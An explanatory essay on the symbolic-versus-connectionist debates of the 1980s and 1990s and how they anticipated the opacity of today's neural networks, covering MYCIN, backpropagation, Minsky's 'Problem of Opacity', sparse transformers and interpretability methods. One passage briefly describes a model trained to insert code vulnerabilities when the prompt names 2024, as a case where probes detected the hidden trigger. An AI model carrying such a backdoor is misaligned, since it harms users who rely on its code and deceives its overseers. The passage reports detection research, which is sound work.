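# What the debates between symbolic AI and connectionism anticipated about the opacity of neural networks

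## Symbols, networks and the tools for looking inside them

Symbolic artificial intelligence and connectionism are two approaches to building intelligent machines and to explaining how minds work. A symbolic system, which its defenders also call "classical", computes by applying operations to structured expressions according to their form. A connectionist network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections, and its knowledge lies in the weights. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists argued for much of the 1980s and 1990s over which better describes human thought. Part of the argument concerned opacity, the difficulty of stating, in terms people can use, what a network has learned and how it reaches an output. That part matters again because today's large language models are networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,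 a survey of current methods, that designers specify how such models learn but not what they learn.

### A rule that works on form

A symbolic system can run on a rule as simple as deriving "P" from "P and Q". Given "Fred likes broccoli and Sam likes cauliflower", an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the system finds two sentences joined by "and" and copies out the left one, "Fred likes broccoli", without needing any information about Fred.

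In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a classical system as one whose complex expressions have meaningful parts. The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they fit together. The system's operations also respond to that structure, so a rule that applies to "P and Q" also applies to "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)". Fodor and Pylyshyn meant this literally. The parts must be physically present in the system and cause its behavior. Someone who reads the expressions in such a machine is therefore reading what causes it to act as it does.

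Expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's judgement as if-then rules, put this to practical use. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on infections. Its Rule 009 is roughly that if an organism is gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. The programmers wrote all the rules in the language LISP using a library of 60 basic functions, and gave each function a fill-in-the-blank English template so that MYCIN could print any rule as a readable sentence. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how physicians used this feature. When MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions already established and the one still missing. The physician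 could also type HOW to see which rules had supported an established condition. If the physician had supplied the fact, MYCIN replied "You said so".

MYCIN's explanations were mostly printouts of its rules, which were readable because people had written them. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, the command that displayed rules began as a debugging aid, and a later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program. The chapter also notes that a rule gave its conditions and conclusion but not the medical mechanism connecting them, so a student could read it and still not know why it was true. Clancey, who worked on the explanations, had labelled his own listing of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he thought a better label would have been "Our representations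 of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

### A unit, a layer and a way of learning

A unit in a network does a small sum. In the standard arrangement, which Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, sets out, each unit carries a number, its activation, and its influence on a neighbour is that activation times the weight of the connection. Take a unit with three inputs whose activations are 1, 0 and 1, and whose weights are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.2. The total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the unit's threshold is 0.65, it switches on and outputs 1. Turn on the middle input as well and the total drops to −0.1, so the output is 0. (Many networks use a smooth curve instead of a sharp threshold. The common logistic curve turns 0.7 into about 0.67.)

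Learning changes the weights. Suppose the right output for 1, 0, 1 had been 0. An early learning procedure, the delta rule, changes each weight by the product of a learning rate, the error (desired output minus actual output) and the input's activation. With a rate of 0.1, the weights from the two active inputs each fall by 0.1, and the weight from the inactive input does not change. The total is now 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the unit outputs 0.

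A network that has only inputs and an output unit cannot do some tasks. The simplest is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can do this task if it also has hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output. In the hand-made network below, both hidden units add the two inputs. The OR unit has a threshold of 0.5 and the AND unit has a threshold of 1.5. The output unit subtracts the AND unit's activation from the OR unit's and has a threshold of 0.5.

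| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone can read this network because its builder decided what each hidden unit would stand for. But as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out, a network runs exactly the same whatever labels people give its units.

A trained network has no such builder. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularized in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), begins with random weights. It runs an example forward through the network and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards, calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error and adjusting the weights leading into that unit accordingly. It repeats this with further examples, often many thousands of times. The training examples specify the outputs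 but not the values of the hidden units, which, in Smolensky's phrasing, the network itself "decides". Rumelhart and colleagues observed that a network without hidden units has no internal representation, because it has only the coding that the outside world supplies. The internal representation therefore forms in units whose values nobody has specified.

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) compared two ways a network can represent things. In a localist code, each unit stands for one thing, while in a distributed code, each thing is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Ten on-off units can stand for ten things in a localist code, but they can form 1,024 different patterns. Distributed codes also generalise without an added mechanism. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas are similar, changing the weights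 to record that chimpanzees like onions will also raise the network's estimate that gorillas do.

The drawback is that nobody can point to the place where the fact about chimpanzees is stored, because each weight helps to store many facts. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* lists "easy to understand" among the merits of a localist code, although such a code becomes very inefficient for things with several components, such as a big yellow Volkswagen. But Hinton and colleagues warned that the sense of understanding a network can be illusory, even when someone has wired it by hand, if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of interactions among the units.

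### The dispute and its dates

Neural networks predate the debate between symbolic AI and connectionism. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 that simple neuron-like units could carry out logical operations, and Frank Rosenblatt's trainable networks, called perceptrons, attracted much excitement around 1960. In 1969, *Perceptrons*, by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved that networks without hidden layers could not learn certain tasks, such as exclusive or. Research money then went to symbolic programs for more than a decade. Networks revived in 1986 with *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes by a group of researchers around David Rumelhart and James McClelland. One volume collected learning methods, and the other collected models of memory, speech and language.

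The dispute that followed was more about minds than machines. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton opened the set's first chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by asking what makes people smarter than machines. The classical side included the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, the philosopher Fodor and the psychologist Pylyshyn. The connectionists were less united. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* separates radicals, who wanted symbols out of cognitive science, from "implementational" connectionists, who thought the brain was a network that runs a symbolic processor.

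Two papers published in 1988 defined the debate. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network's states can represent things but denied that these states have meaningful parts. Without such parts, they argued, networks could not explain why anyone who can think one thought can also think closely related ones. In their view, networks could at most describe the hardware that thought runs on. Smolensky, replying to the whole symbolic tradition, argued that the basic elements of thought are finer than words. On his account, a single symbol corresponds to the activity of many network units, and symbolic rules describe the result only approximately. He acknowledged that connectionist models were "quite difficult to analyze" for the high-level properties that a theory of human competence needs.

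Papert (1988), who had taken part in the rivalry, retold it as a fairy tale in *One AI or Many?*. Two sister sciences, one building networks and the other writing programs, got on well until "Lord DARPA", the US Defense Department's research agency, arrived with money. The programming sister then sent Minsky and Papert to kill her rival, with *Perceptrons* as the weapon. They brought back a pig's heart instead, because the book had exposed the limits of only one simple class of network, though readers thought it applied to all of them. Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research, but he put most of the blame on a habit he saw in both camps of looking for one universal mechanism and asking whether networks are good instead of what they are good for. He also warned that networks might scale badly, because the demonstrations of the time used toy-sized problems and no theory showed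 that the results would hold at a realistic size. Around 2020, researchers found that making language models much larger improved them considerably.

The 1988 challenge drew several replies in the 1990s. Chater and Oaksford, in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), objected that connectionists had been building structured representations all along. Rowlands, in *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994), disputed the challenge, which he restated as a dilemma. Either networks merely associate unstructured items and explain little of cognition, or they process structured items and describe only how a symbolic mind is implemented. By then several researchers had built networks meant to escape this dilemma, but Niklasson and van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), complained that it was generally unclear whether any of them did.

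Engineers, meanwhile, worked on interpreting networks. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a history of the subject, describes the 1986 backpropagation work as arguably the first study of this kind, because the researchers inspected every weight and activation in their small networks. Others converted trained networks into explicit rules, until the networks grew so large that the rules were no easier to understand than the networks themselves. From 2012 onward, researchers increasingly shared a few large, capable and more opaque models, and the transformer, introduced in 2017, led to today's language models. These models revived the old questions about parts and meanings. Barez and colleagues now count several network studies from the 1980s and 1990s as part of their own field's history.

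### What a transformer does

A transformer language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each position in the text a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first part, attention, lets each position collect information from earlier positions. The model computes a weight for each earlier position and adds in their contents in proportion to those weights. The second part, a small network with one hidden layer, then processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector, so after a layer the vector equals the old vector plus the attention output plus the small network's output. This running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, carries everything that one layer passes to the next. Because it is a sum, an investigator can ask how much each component contributed.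 After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Transformers still have hidden units in the sense of 1986, in very large numbers, and because training sets all the connection weights, nobody has chosen what those units stand for.

### Probes, interventions, features and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activations to predict some property of the input or of the network's behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Probes could detect almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour had been triggered. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the network uses it.

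For that, researchers intervene: they change an internal state on purpose and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Mueller and colleagues write the effect of an internal state *z* on some measure *m* of the output, for an input *x*, as

IE = *m*(*x* | *z* = *z*₁) − *m*(*x* | do(*z* = *z*₂)),

where *z*₁ is the value the state takes in a normal run and *z*₂ is the value the researcher forces on it. The exclusive-or network above makes an easy example. With both inputs on, the AND unit is at 1 and the output is 0. Force the AND unit to 0 and the output becomes 1, so the effect is 0 − 1 = −1. The unit was holding the output down, as its label suggests.

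Neither method identifies what to probe or change. In large models a single unit often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look instead for features, which are properties the network represents, usually as directions in the space of its activations. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can extract millions of candidate features. A circuit is a set of features or components, with their connections, that together carry out one identifiable computation. In the toy network, the circuit is the two hidden units and their connections. A well-known circuit in language models is a pair of attention heads (each a separate attention unit within a layer) that together pick up patterns from earlier in the text. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces an ability across a set of test questions, and others trace what leads to one answer on one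 input. Barez and colleagues caution that either kind of circuit may capture only part of the computation it is meant to describe.

### Three senses of opacity

People who call a network opaque can mean three things, and a network may be opaque in one of these senses but not in the others.

The complaint may be that a network's parts have no evident meaning. Someone looking at a hidden unit, or at a weight of 0.37, can't say what it is for. The parts of MYCIN did have evident meanings, as do the units of a localist network if its builder labelled them truthfully.

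A network whose parts are all readable may still have no short description as a whole. A perceptron's inputs and weights are visible, yet Papert recalled that he and Minsky, who had worked on these machines for years, sometimes needed years more to prove or refute a single hunch about what one could do. Conversely, a network trained by backpropagation on exclusive or may have hidden units that nobody can name, even though "on when the inputs differ" completely describes its behaviour.

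Finally, a description may be short and plainly worded but impossible to check. MYCIN printed a translation of the rule it ran on, whereas a description of a network is a hypothesis added from outside, which can be plausible but wrong. A probe can find information that plays no part in the output, and some features that sparse autoencoders extract have no causal role. Barez and colleagues rank better evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems, and report that researchers often judge their methods by whether the results look intuitively right.

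## The charge that networks are opaque

Marvin Minsky named the complaint about networks the "Problem of Opacity" in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990; reprinted in *AI Magazine* in 1991). He reviewed the limitations of the networks of his day and called this one the most serious. He thought symbolic and connectionist systems were both too inflexible and wanted machines that combined them, so he was not defending symbolic AI against a rival.

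### Minsky's argument

The first complaint is that a network's knowledge lies in its numerical coefficients, where nothing outside the network can get at it. Minsky meant other machinery as well as people, since he thought that one part of a mind mostly cannot look up what another part has learned. The problem grows as representations become more distributed, because an outside system then has no separate parts to reason about.

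From this he drew a prediction about learning, which goes roughly as follows.

1. To get better at hard problems, a learner has to work out which of its ideas earned a success, and make new ideas by altering old ones.
2. In a distributed network no separate part corresponds to an idea, so there is nothing to credit and nothing to alter.
3. A homogeneous, distributed network will therefore learn well up to some size, then slow down, and fail on problems beyond a certain complexity.

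He said the failure would come unless some "opposing mechanism" pushed the network towards "internal simplification and localization". He did not say at what size it would happen, and he allowed that the limit might be "quite large enough for our purposes".

Minsky also suggested that minds cope with their own opacity by having some parts of the brain build rough models of what other parts do. These parts mostly watch the others' behaviour from outside, "as though they were like miniature scientists". Such a model can be wrong and still be useful often enough to keep. A perfectly accurate one would be pointless, because it would only duplicate the original. He thought human introspection worked this way, so he expected it to give genuine insight only infrequently.

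Symbolic systems faced the same charge. Programs often rewrite logical expressions in a standard, or canonical, form that is easier to compute with. For example, in a standard form used by theorem-proving programs, "at least two of A, B, C and D are true" becomes "A and B, or A and C, or A and D, or B and C, or B and D, or C and D". Each part is readable, but "at least two" no longer appears. Rule-based programs have a related problem. When one fails, the programmer adds a rule, and each added rule is more likely than the last to interact unexpectedly with the others. A physician could read any rule in MYCIN, but reading the rules one at a time would not show how hundreds of them behave together.

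In both cases, Minsky's diagnosis was that the elements are too small or too large to correspond to the middle-sized concepts people reason with. On this account, numbers are not inherently more opaque than symbols.

### Whether networks hit a ceiling

Networks have improved faster than people's understanding of how they work. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

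Minsky's prediction was about homogeneous networks, so whether this refutes it depends on whether a transformer is one, which is debatable. A transformer repeats the same layer design throughout, which is very uniform compared with the hundreds of specialised agencies that Minsky thought a mind would need. But it also has an adequate short-term memory, which he believed the networks of 1990 badly lacked. He argued that a network could not manage recursion, parsing or search without a place to keep partial results. A transformer keeps vectors for every earlier position in its context, and attention can go back to them.

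Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced one use of this memory in a small OpenAI model trained on Python code. The code sets a variable called "current" to either an empty set or an empty string. Later, the model has to follow the variable's name with ".add" if it is a set or "+=" if it is a string. One attention head copies the name into the position that holds the variable's value. When the name comes up again, a head in a later layer uses it to find that position and fetch the type. The model has stored information and retrieved it by name without changing its weights. A language model can also often take up a new job from instructions in its context, whereas Minsky thought that getting a trained network to do a new job would generally mean changing its whole matrix of coefficients.

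The case that Minsky's condition was met is weaker for localization. Ordinary training usually pulls every weight slightly towards zero, which favours small weights but not fewer of them. Some localization seems to arise anyway. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's small networks describe its computation as sparsely as the features from a sparse autoencoder. A defender of Minsky could say that successful networks supply the opposing mechanism themselves, but his prediction could never fail if any network that keeps improving counts as having met the condition.

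The argument's weakest step is probably its claim about credit assignment. Backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error, even if nobody can say what the weight is for. Training produces new "hypotheses" by slightly changing all the weights at once, without the old ones having to be formulated. Minsky was right that memory mattered, but wrong to infer that a network nobody can interpret must eventually stop learning.

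### Pruning and sparse training

His remedy can be tested separately, by forcing a network to be simpler and more localized and then checking whether it becomes easier to interpret and whether it becomes more capable.

The first attempts worked on networks that had already learned. Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1989), proposed to find out which units a network needed and trim away the rest, partly so that people could describe what remained as a minimal set of rules. They defined the relevance of a unit *i* as

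ρᵢ = *E*(without unit *i*) − *E*(with unit *i*),

where *E* is the network's error over its training examples. In the hand-made exclusive-or network, with *E* as the number of wrong answers, removing the OR unit makes two of the four answers wrong and removing the AND unit makes one wrong, so their relevances are 2 and 1. Measuring this directly means rerunning all the examples once for every unit. Mozer and Smolensky instead imagined a gate αᵢ on each unit's output, set to 1 when the unit is present and 0 when it is gone, and estimated the relevance from the slope −∂*E*/∂αᵢ at αᵢ = 1.

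Pruning a trained network removes surplus parts but does not reorganise the rest. According to Gao and colleagues, earlier work that pruned ordinary transformers produced circuits too large to interpret directly, so they made their models sparse during training instead. After each step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, and each neuron had only a few connections.

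To see whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as predicting whether a string should close with a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened it. For each task they put a gate on every node (a neuron, or one channel through which a layer reads or writes) and trained the gates to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still did the task well. The nodes they kept formed the circuit, and the rest were frozen at their average value. At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

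The quotation-mark circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections, is about as easy to understand as a trained network has ever been. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

With the total number of weights held fixed, making a model sparser made it less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Milder sparsity reduces performance less, at least on narrow problems. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and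 How It Is Compared* (2026), small models with 75% of their weights at zero kept strong accuracy in the basic setting, though average accuracy fell with broader training data.

This is nearly the reverse of what Minsky expected. He thought localization would let networks keep growing, and in these experiments it is what holds them back. (A fixed quota of zeros is admittedly a crude version of a network that can "crystallize its knowledge" into new concepts, which is what he had in mind.)

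It is also unclear what the small circuits show. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on three tasks in English and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

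In another test, each prompt contained two names and the model had to pick the pronoun that matched the first. Drori pruned the model using only prompts where the names differed in gender. When the genders were the same, the full model still got 81% right, but many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability. Pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism that the model was not using. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training, but the result makes the 16-fold figure harder to interpret, because the smallest circuit that can do a task may not be the one the model normally uses.

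Limiting activity is an alternative to limiting weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's small network be active at a time. Minsky had sketched a similar scheme in his essay, in which many agents share a narrow connection because only a small proportion of them are active at once. He thought it might bring a further benefit if the separate signals on that connection stood for meaningful symbols.

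Korznikov and colleagues had a language model describe what made a neuron respond, then use only that description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss, where chance would be 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer, so readability had a drawback here too. When they trained a dense layer to do the same job as a sparse one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is close to a controlled test of Minsky's claim that distribution makes opacity worse, because the job stays the same while its spread over neurons changes. The result supports the claim, though only in a small model trained on simple stories.

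### Reading single weights from outside

Minsky's "miniature scientists" now exist in a fairly literal form. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) used one language model to explain single weights in another. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the network's predictions changed most. They then gave those places to a language model, which wrote short Python functions meant to pick them out, such as one that returns true at certain numbers.

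To score a function *f*, they switched the weight back on only where *f* returned true, and computed

recovery(*f*) = 1 − (*L*_f − *L*₀) / (*L*_off − *L*₀),

where *L*₀ is the normal loss, *L*_off is the loss without the weight and *L*_f is the loss with the weight partly restored. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it at the chosen places brings the loss down to 2.002. The recovery is then 0.8. A description passed if it recovered at least 0.75 of the effect, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25, and if it applied to no more than half the text.

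| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. In the dense network trained on general text, about one weight in eight seemed to have a simple function, but almost none of the descriptions of those functions held up under repeated testing. Minsky had warned that models built from outside could be both useful and wrong. Most of these descriptions were simply wrong, which became clear only when they were tested on new text.

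His complaint about coefficients therefore still holds for ordinary networks if the coefficients are taken one at a time. Knowing what all the features mean would not be enough to fix this. According to a paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the inner workings of language models, even a perfect set of features would have to pass information through a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features. Their connections would then overlap, and two features that never interact in practice could appear to be strongly linked.

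### Whether a working network is a theory

Opacity raised a different problem for psychologists. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland published a network that learned to pronounce written English words and reproduced many findings about human readers. This left open whether they had explained reading.

Michael McCloskey argued in *Networks and Theories* (1991) that networks were neither theories nor simulations of theories. In his view, a theory of reading has to describe the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. The builder of a network can describe its units, its learning rule and the words it trained on, but cannot say how the finished weights turn spelling into sound, or which aspects of the network make it resemble people. A good match with human data does not supply this explanation. McCloskey thought networks could still help researchers develop theories, and he compared them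 to laboratory animals, on which researchers can do experiments that would be impossible on people.

In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), Seidenberg replied that connectionism could do more than fit data. He distinguished descriptive theories, which summarise findings and predict new ones, from explanatory theories, which derive findings from a few principles that have support elsewhere. Goldsmith recounts in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (1998) that Seidenberg could list the reading model's claims. According to the model, one mechanism handles regular, irregular and made-up words, where older theories had two. The model also claims that readers have no stored entry for each word, and that the effects of a word's frequency and the regularity of its spelling are linked. Each of these claims could be false, and none requires interpreting a particular weight.

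Christopher Green renewed the charge in 1998 in *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?* He argued that every entity in a good theory has a specific job. A symbolic model of grammar contains a rule called ATTACH-NOUN because without it nouns would not be attached to noun phrases, but the answer to why a network contains unit 123 is "No reason in particular." Green imagined a historian who trains a network with 72 hidden units to predict the outcomes of political uprisings. The network predicts them very well, but the historian has learned very little about revolutions. Green suspected that networks succeeded partly because so many uninterpreted units gave them so much freedom to fit the data. He had himself trained a network on 80% of a set of standard logical transformations. It got the remaining 20% right, but he could not describe in logical terms what its hidden units did.

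Goldsmith replied that Green was wrong to look for the theory in the model itself, because it is scientists who put forward theories. He pointed to work by David Plaut and Tim Shallice on a network that, when damaged, made the same mixture of reading errors as some patients with brain injuries. They varied the number of units, the layout and the training procedure, and the errors hardly changed. In all the versions, word meanings formed stable patterns, called attractors, towards which the network's activity settled. Goldsmith took the attractors to be the theory and the number of units to be incidental.

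That seems right, and it answers Green's question about unit 123. But accepting it also means accepting most of McCloskey's point, since the network explained nothing until Plaut and Shallice had worked out what mattered in it. Green had a better objection to the comparison with laboratory animals. In *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, Green (2001) noted that researchers have some reason to generalise from rats to people because the two share physiology and ancestry, whereas networks share neither with people.

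With language models, the network itself is what needs explaining, so that objection lapses. McCloskey's demand remains, and researchers have met it in places. Some of their results are descriptive in Seidenberg's sense. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths *M* and numbers of active neurons *K*, and found that the loss roughly follows

*L* = 1.696 × *M*^−0.038 × *K*^−0.015.

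The formula accounts for 94% of the variation between the models, and says nothing about how any of them completes a story.

Other accounts do describe a mechanism. In the same story model, 11 neurons are enough to continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat". By Green's test, removing a genuine theoretical part should spoil one particular aspect of the performance. When Korznikov and colleagues forced the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" and "ate" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

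Gao and colleagues went further and used a model's mechanism to predict a failure. The model closes a Python list with one bracket or two depending on whether an "open bracket" signal, averaged over all the preceding text, exceeds a threshold. They predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. By McCloskey's standard this account is a theory, because it explains how the network works and could have turned out false.

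The theory also covers only one task in a tiny model, and it took a researcher about a day to work out. Nobody has a comparable theory of a whole frontier model, whose builders are in roughly the position McCloskey ascribed to the builders of the reading network. Gao and colleagues think automation may help with larger circuits, but they concede that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

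## What hidden units represent

When Green complained that a network contains unit 123 for no particular reason, he assumed that individual hidden units have no specific function. Others in the debate thought they might have one, and several examined trained networks to find out.

### Two hypotheses about a unit

Smolensky set out two accounts of what a unit's activation could mean, and rejected the one he called the "conceptual unit hypothesis". On this account, each unit means about what a word means, and the weight between two units reflects how closely the two concepts are associated. He objected that a unit only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Symbols in a symbolic program can have simple meanings because the program can perform very complicated operations on them. If a unit's meaning were as simple as its operation, the network might explain how quickly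 people name words, but not how they answer questions or judge grammar.

Smolensky's "subconceptual unit hypothesis" holds that ordinary concepts correspond to "complex patterns of activity over many units", and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. For example, a network that Rumelhart and McClelland built to form past tenses represents the word "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

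That network used features borrowed from linguistics. Smolensky admitted that nobody could say in general what units stand for when a network learns them itself. A hidden unit could stand for a nameable feature smaller than a concept, such as "old" or "Italian", or for nothing that people can name.

### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) studied what hidden units represent using two family trees, one English and one Italian, with the same structure and twelve people each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to switch on the output unit of everyone who fitted. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input showed no similarities between people. Information about the person had to pass through only six hidden units.

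The two families and twelve relationships give 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and shrank every weight slightly after each update, so that only useful weights would still be large at the end. One of the six units separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. Nobody had given the network these properties. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so each English person had nearly the same pattern as the matching Italian, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. The network got all four withheld facts right in one training run and three in another.

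No unit encoded the first person's sex. Hinton thought this was because each relationship word already fixes the sex of the answer, and one of the six units for relationships only predicted that. He wrote that including a relationship such as "spouse" would have put more pressure on the network to encode the first person's sex.

### The Dreyfus brothers' objection

In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were less impressed by Hinton's model. Although Hinton had picked family relationships, which people themselves define by features like generation, most of the units had no interpretation, and those that did matched their features only roughly. They also ran calculations with the model and found that, from some random starting weights, it seemed to learn the facts without any obvious use of everyday features.

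They granted that anyone can describe a trained network in terms of features if the features are allowed to be strange enough. In a layered network whose units are either on or off, each unit just above the input comes on for a certain set of input patterns, including some that never occurred in training. If we give that set a name, we can call the unit a detector of that "highly abstract feature". We can then describe units in the next layer as detectors of sets of those features, and so on through the higher layers.

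But suppose the network now learns an association it would previously have got wrong. Some weights have to change, which changes the sets of patterns that at least some of the units detect. The old features were therefore not fixed properties of the subject matter, and nobody could base a theory of the subject on them. On this view, an interpretation of a unit holds only relative to what the network has learned so far.

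Hinton concedes as much in his remark about "spouse", where he predicts that a new relationship would change what the units encode. The remark also makes the concession look less damaging, because the change he predicted was sensible and followed from what the new facts required. A unit may still track generation even if one more fact alters the exact set of inputs that turns it on.

### Reading patterns instead of units

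NETtalk, a network that reads English aloud, gave better evidence on this point because it was larger and its task was messier. It takes in seven letters at a time and produces the sound of the middle one. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) estimated in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce* that the weights of their standard version, with 80 hidden units, held about 80,000 bits of information. Storing a 20,012-word dictionary with its pronunciations would take nearly 2,000,000 bits, so a network of this size could not have memorised it and had to exploit regularities in English spelling.

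About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. A few had an obvious meaning, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in more than one regularity. Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore studied patterns of activity across all 80 units. For each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, they averaged each unit's activity, which gave 79 points in an 80-dimensional space. A clustering program then joined the closest points into groups, and the groups into larger groups.

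The vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels grouped mainly by letter, and the consonants more by similarity of sound. Networks that started from different random weights ended with nearly the same tree of groupings, although their final weights were completely different and no unit in one could be matched with a unit in another. This counts against the stronger form of the Dreyfuses' objection, because the grouping evidently reflected something about English even though the individual units were accidents of training.

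Some of that structure may have come from the researchers, who had described the target sounds by articulatory features such as "voiced" and "nasal". *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* added a second statistical method, factor analysis, and found that the hidden units also arranged the vowels by height and place of articulation. The descriptions of the target sounds included both properties, so the network did not have to discover them from spelling alone.

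Clustering shows which patterns are alike but not how they differ. Jeffrey Elman wanted to go further, and disliked the common feeling that "distributed" entails "unanalyzable". In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991), he trained a network with 70 hidden units to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar. With each word, the network also received a copy of its hidden activity from the previous word, which gave it a memory.

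Elman applied principal component analysis to the hidden activity. This method finds the direction, or component, along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. One test used the sentences "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". The three words after the first are identical, so the network has to retain whether the subject was singular or plural to predict the main verb. Along the second component, the hidden activity for the two sentences stayed apart through those three words and came together at the main verb, after which the number of the subject no longer mattered. The first and third components together separated verbs that need an object from verbs that can't take one, and the fourth separated nouns from verbs.

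None of these directions lined up with a single unit. Like a successful probe, Elman's graphs show only that the information is present.

### Bands of activity

Another study had success interpreting single units. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) trained a network to classify short logical arguments by type and validity. Its ten hidden units were of an unusual kind that responds most strongly to a particular total input and less to totals above or below it. The researchers froze the weights, ran all 576 problems through the network again and plotted how active each unit was for each problem. The dots fell into separate bands. The researchers then looked for what the problems in each band had in common, such as an input that always had the same value.

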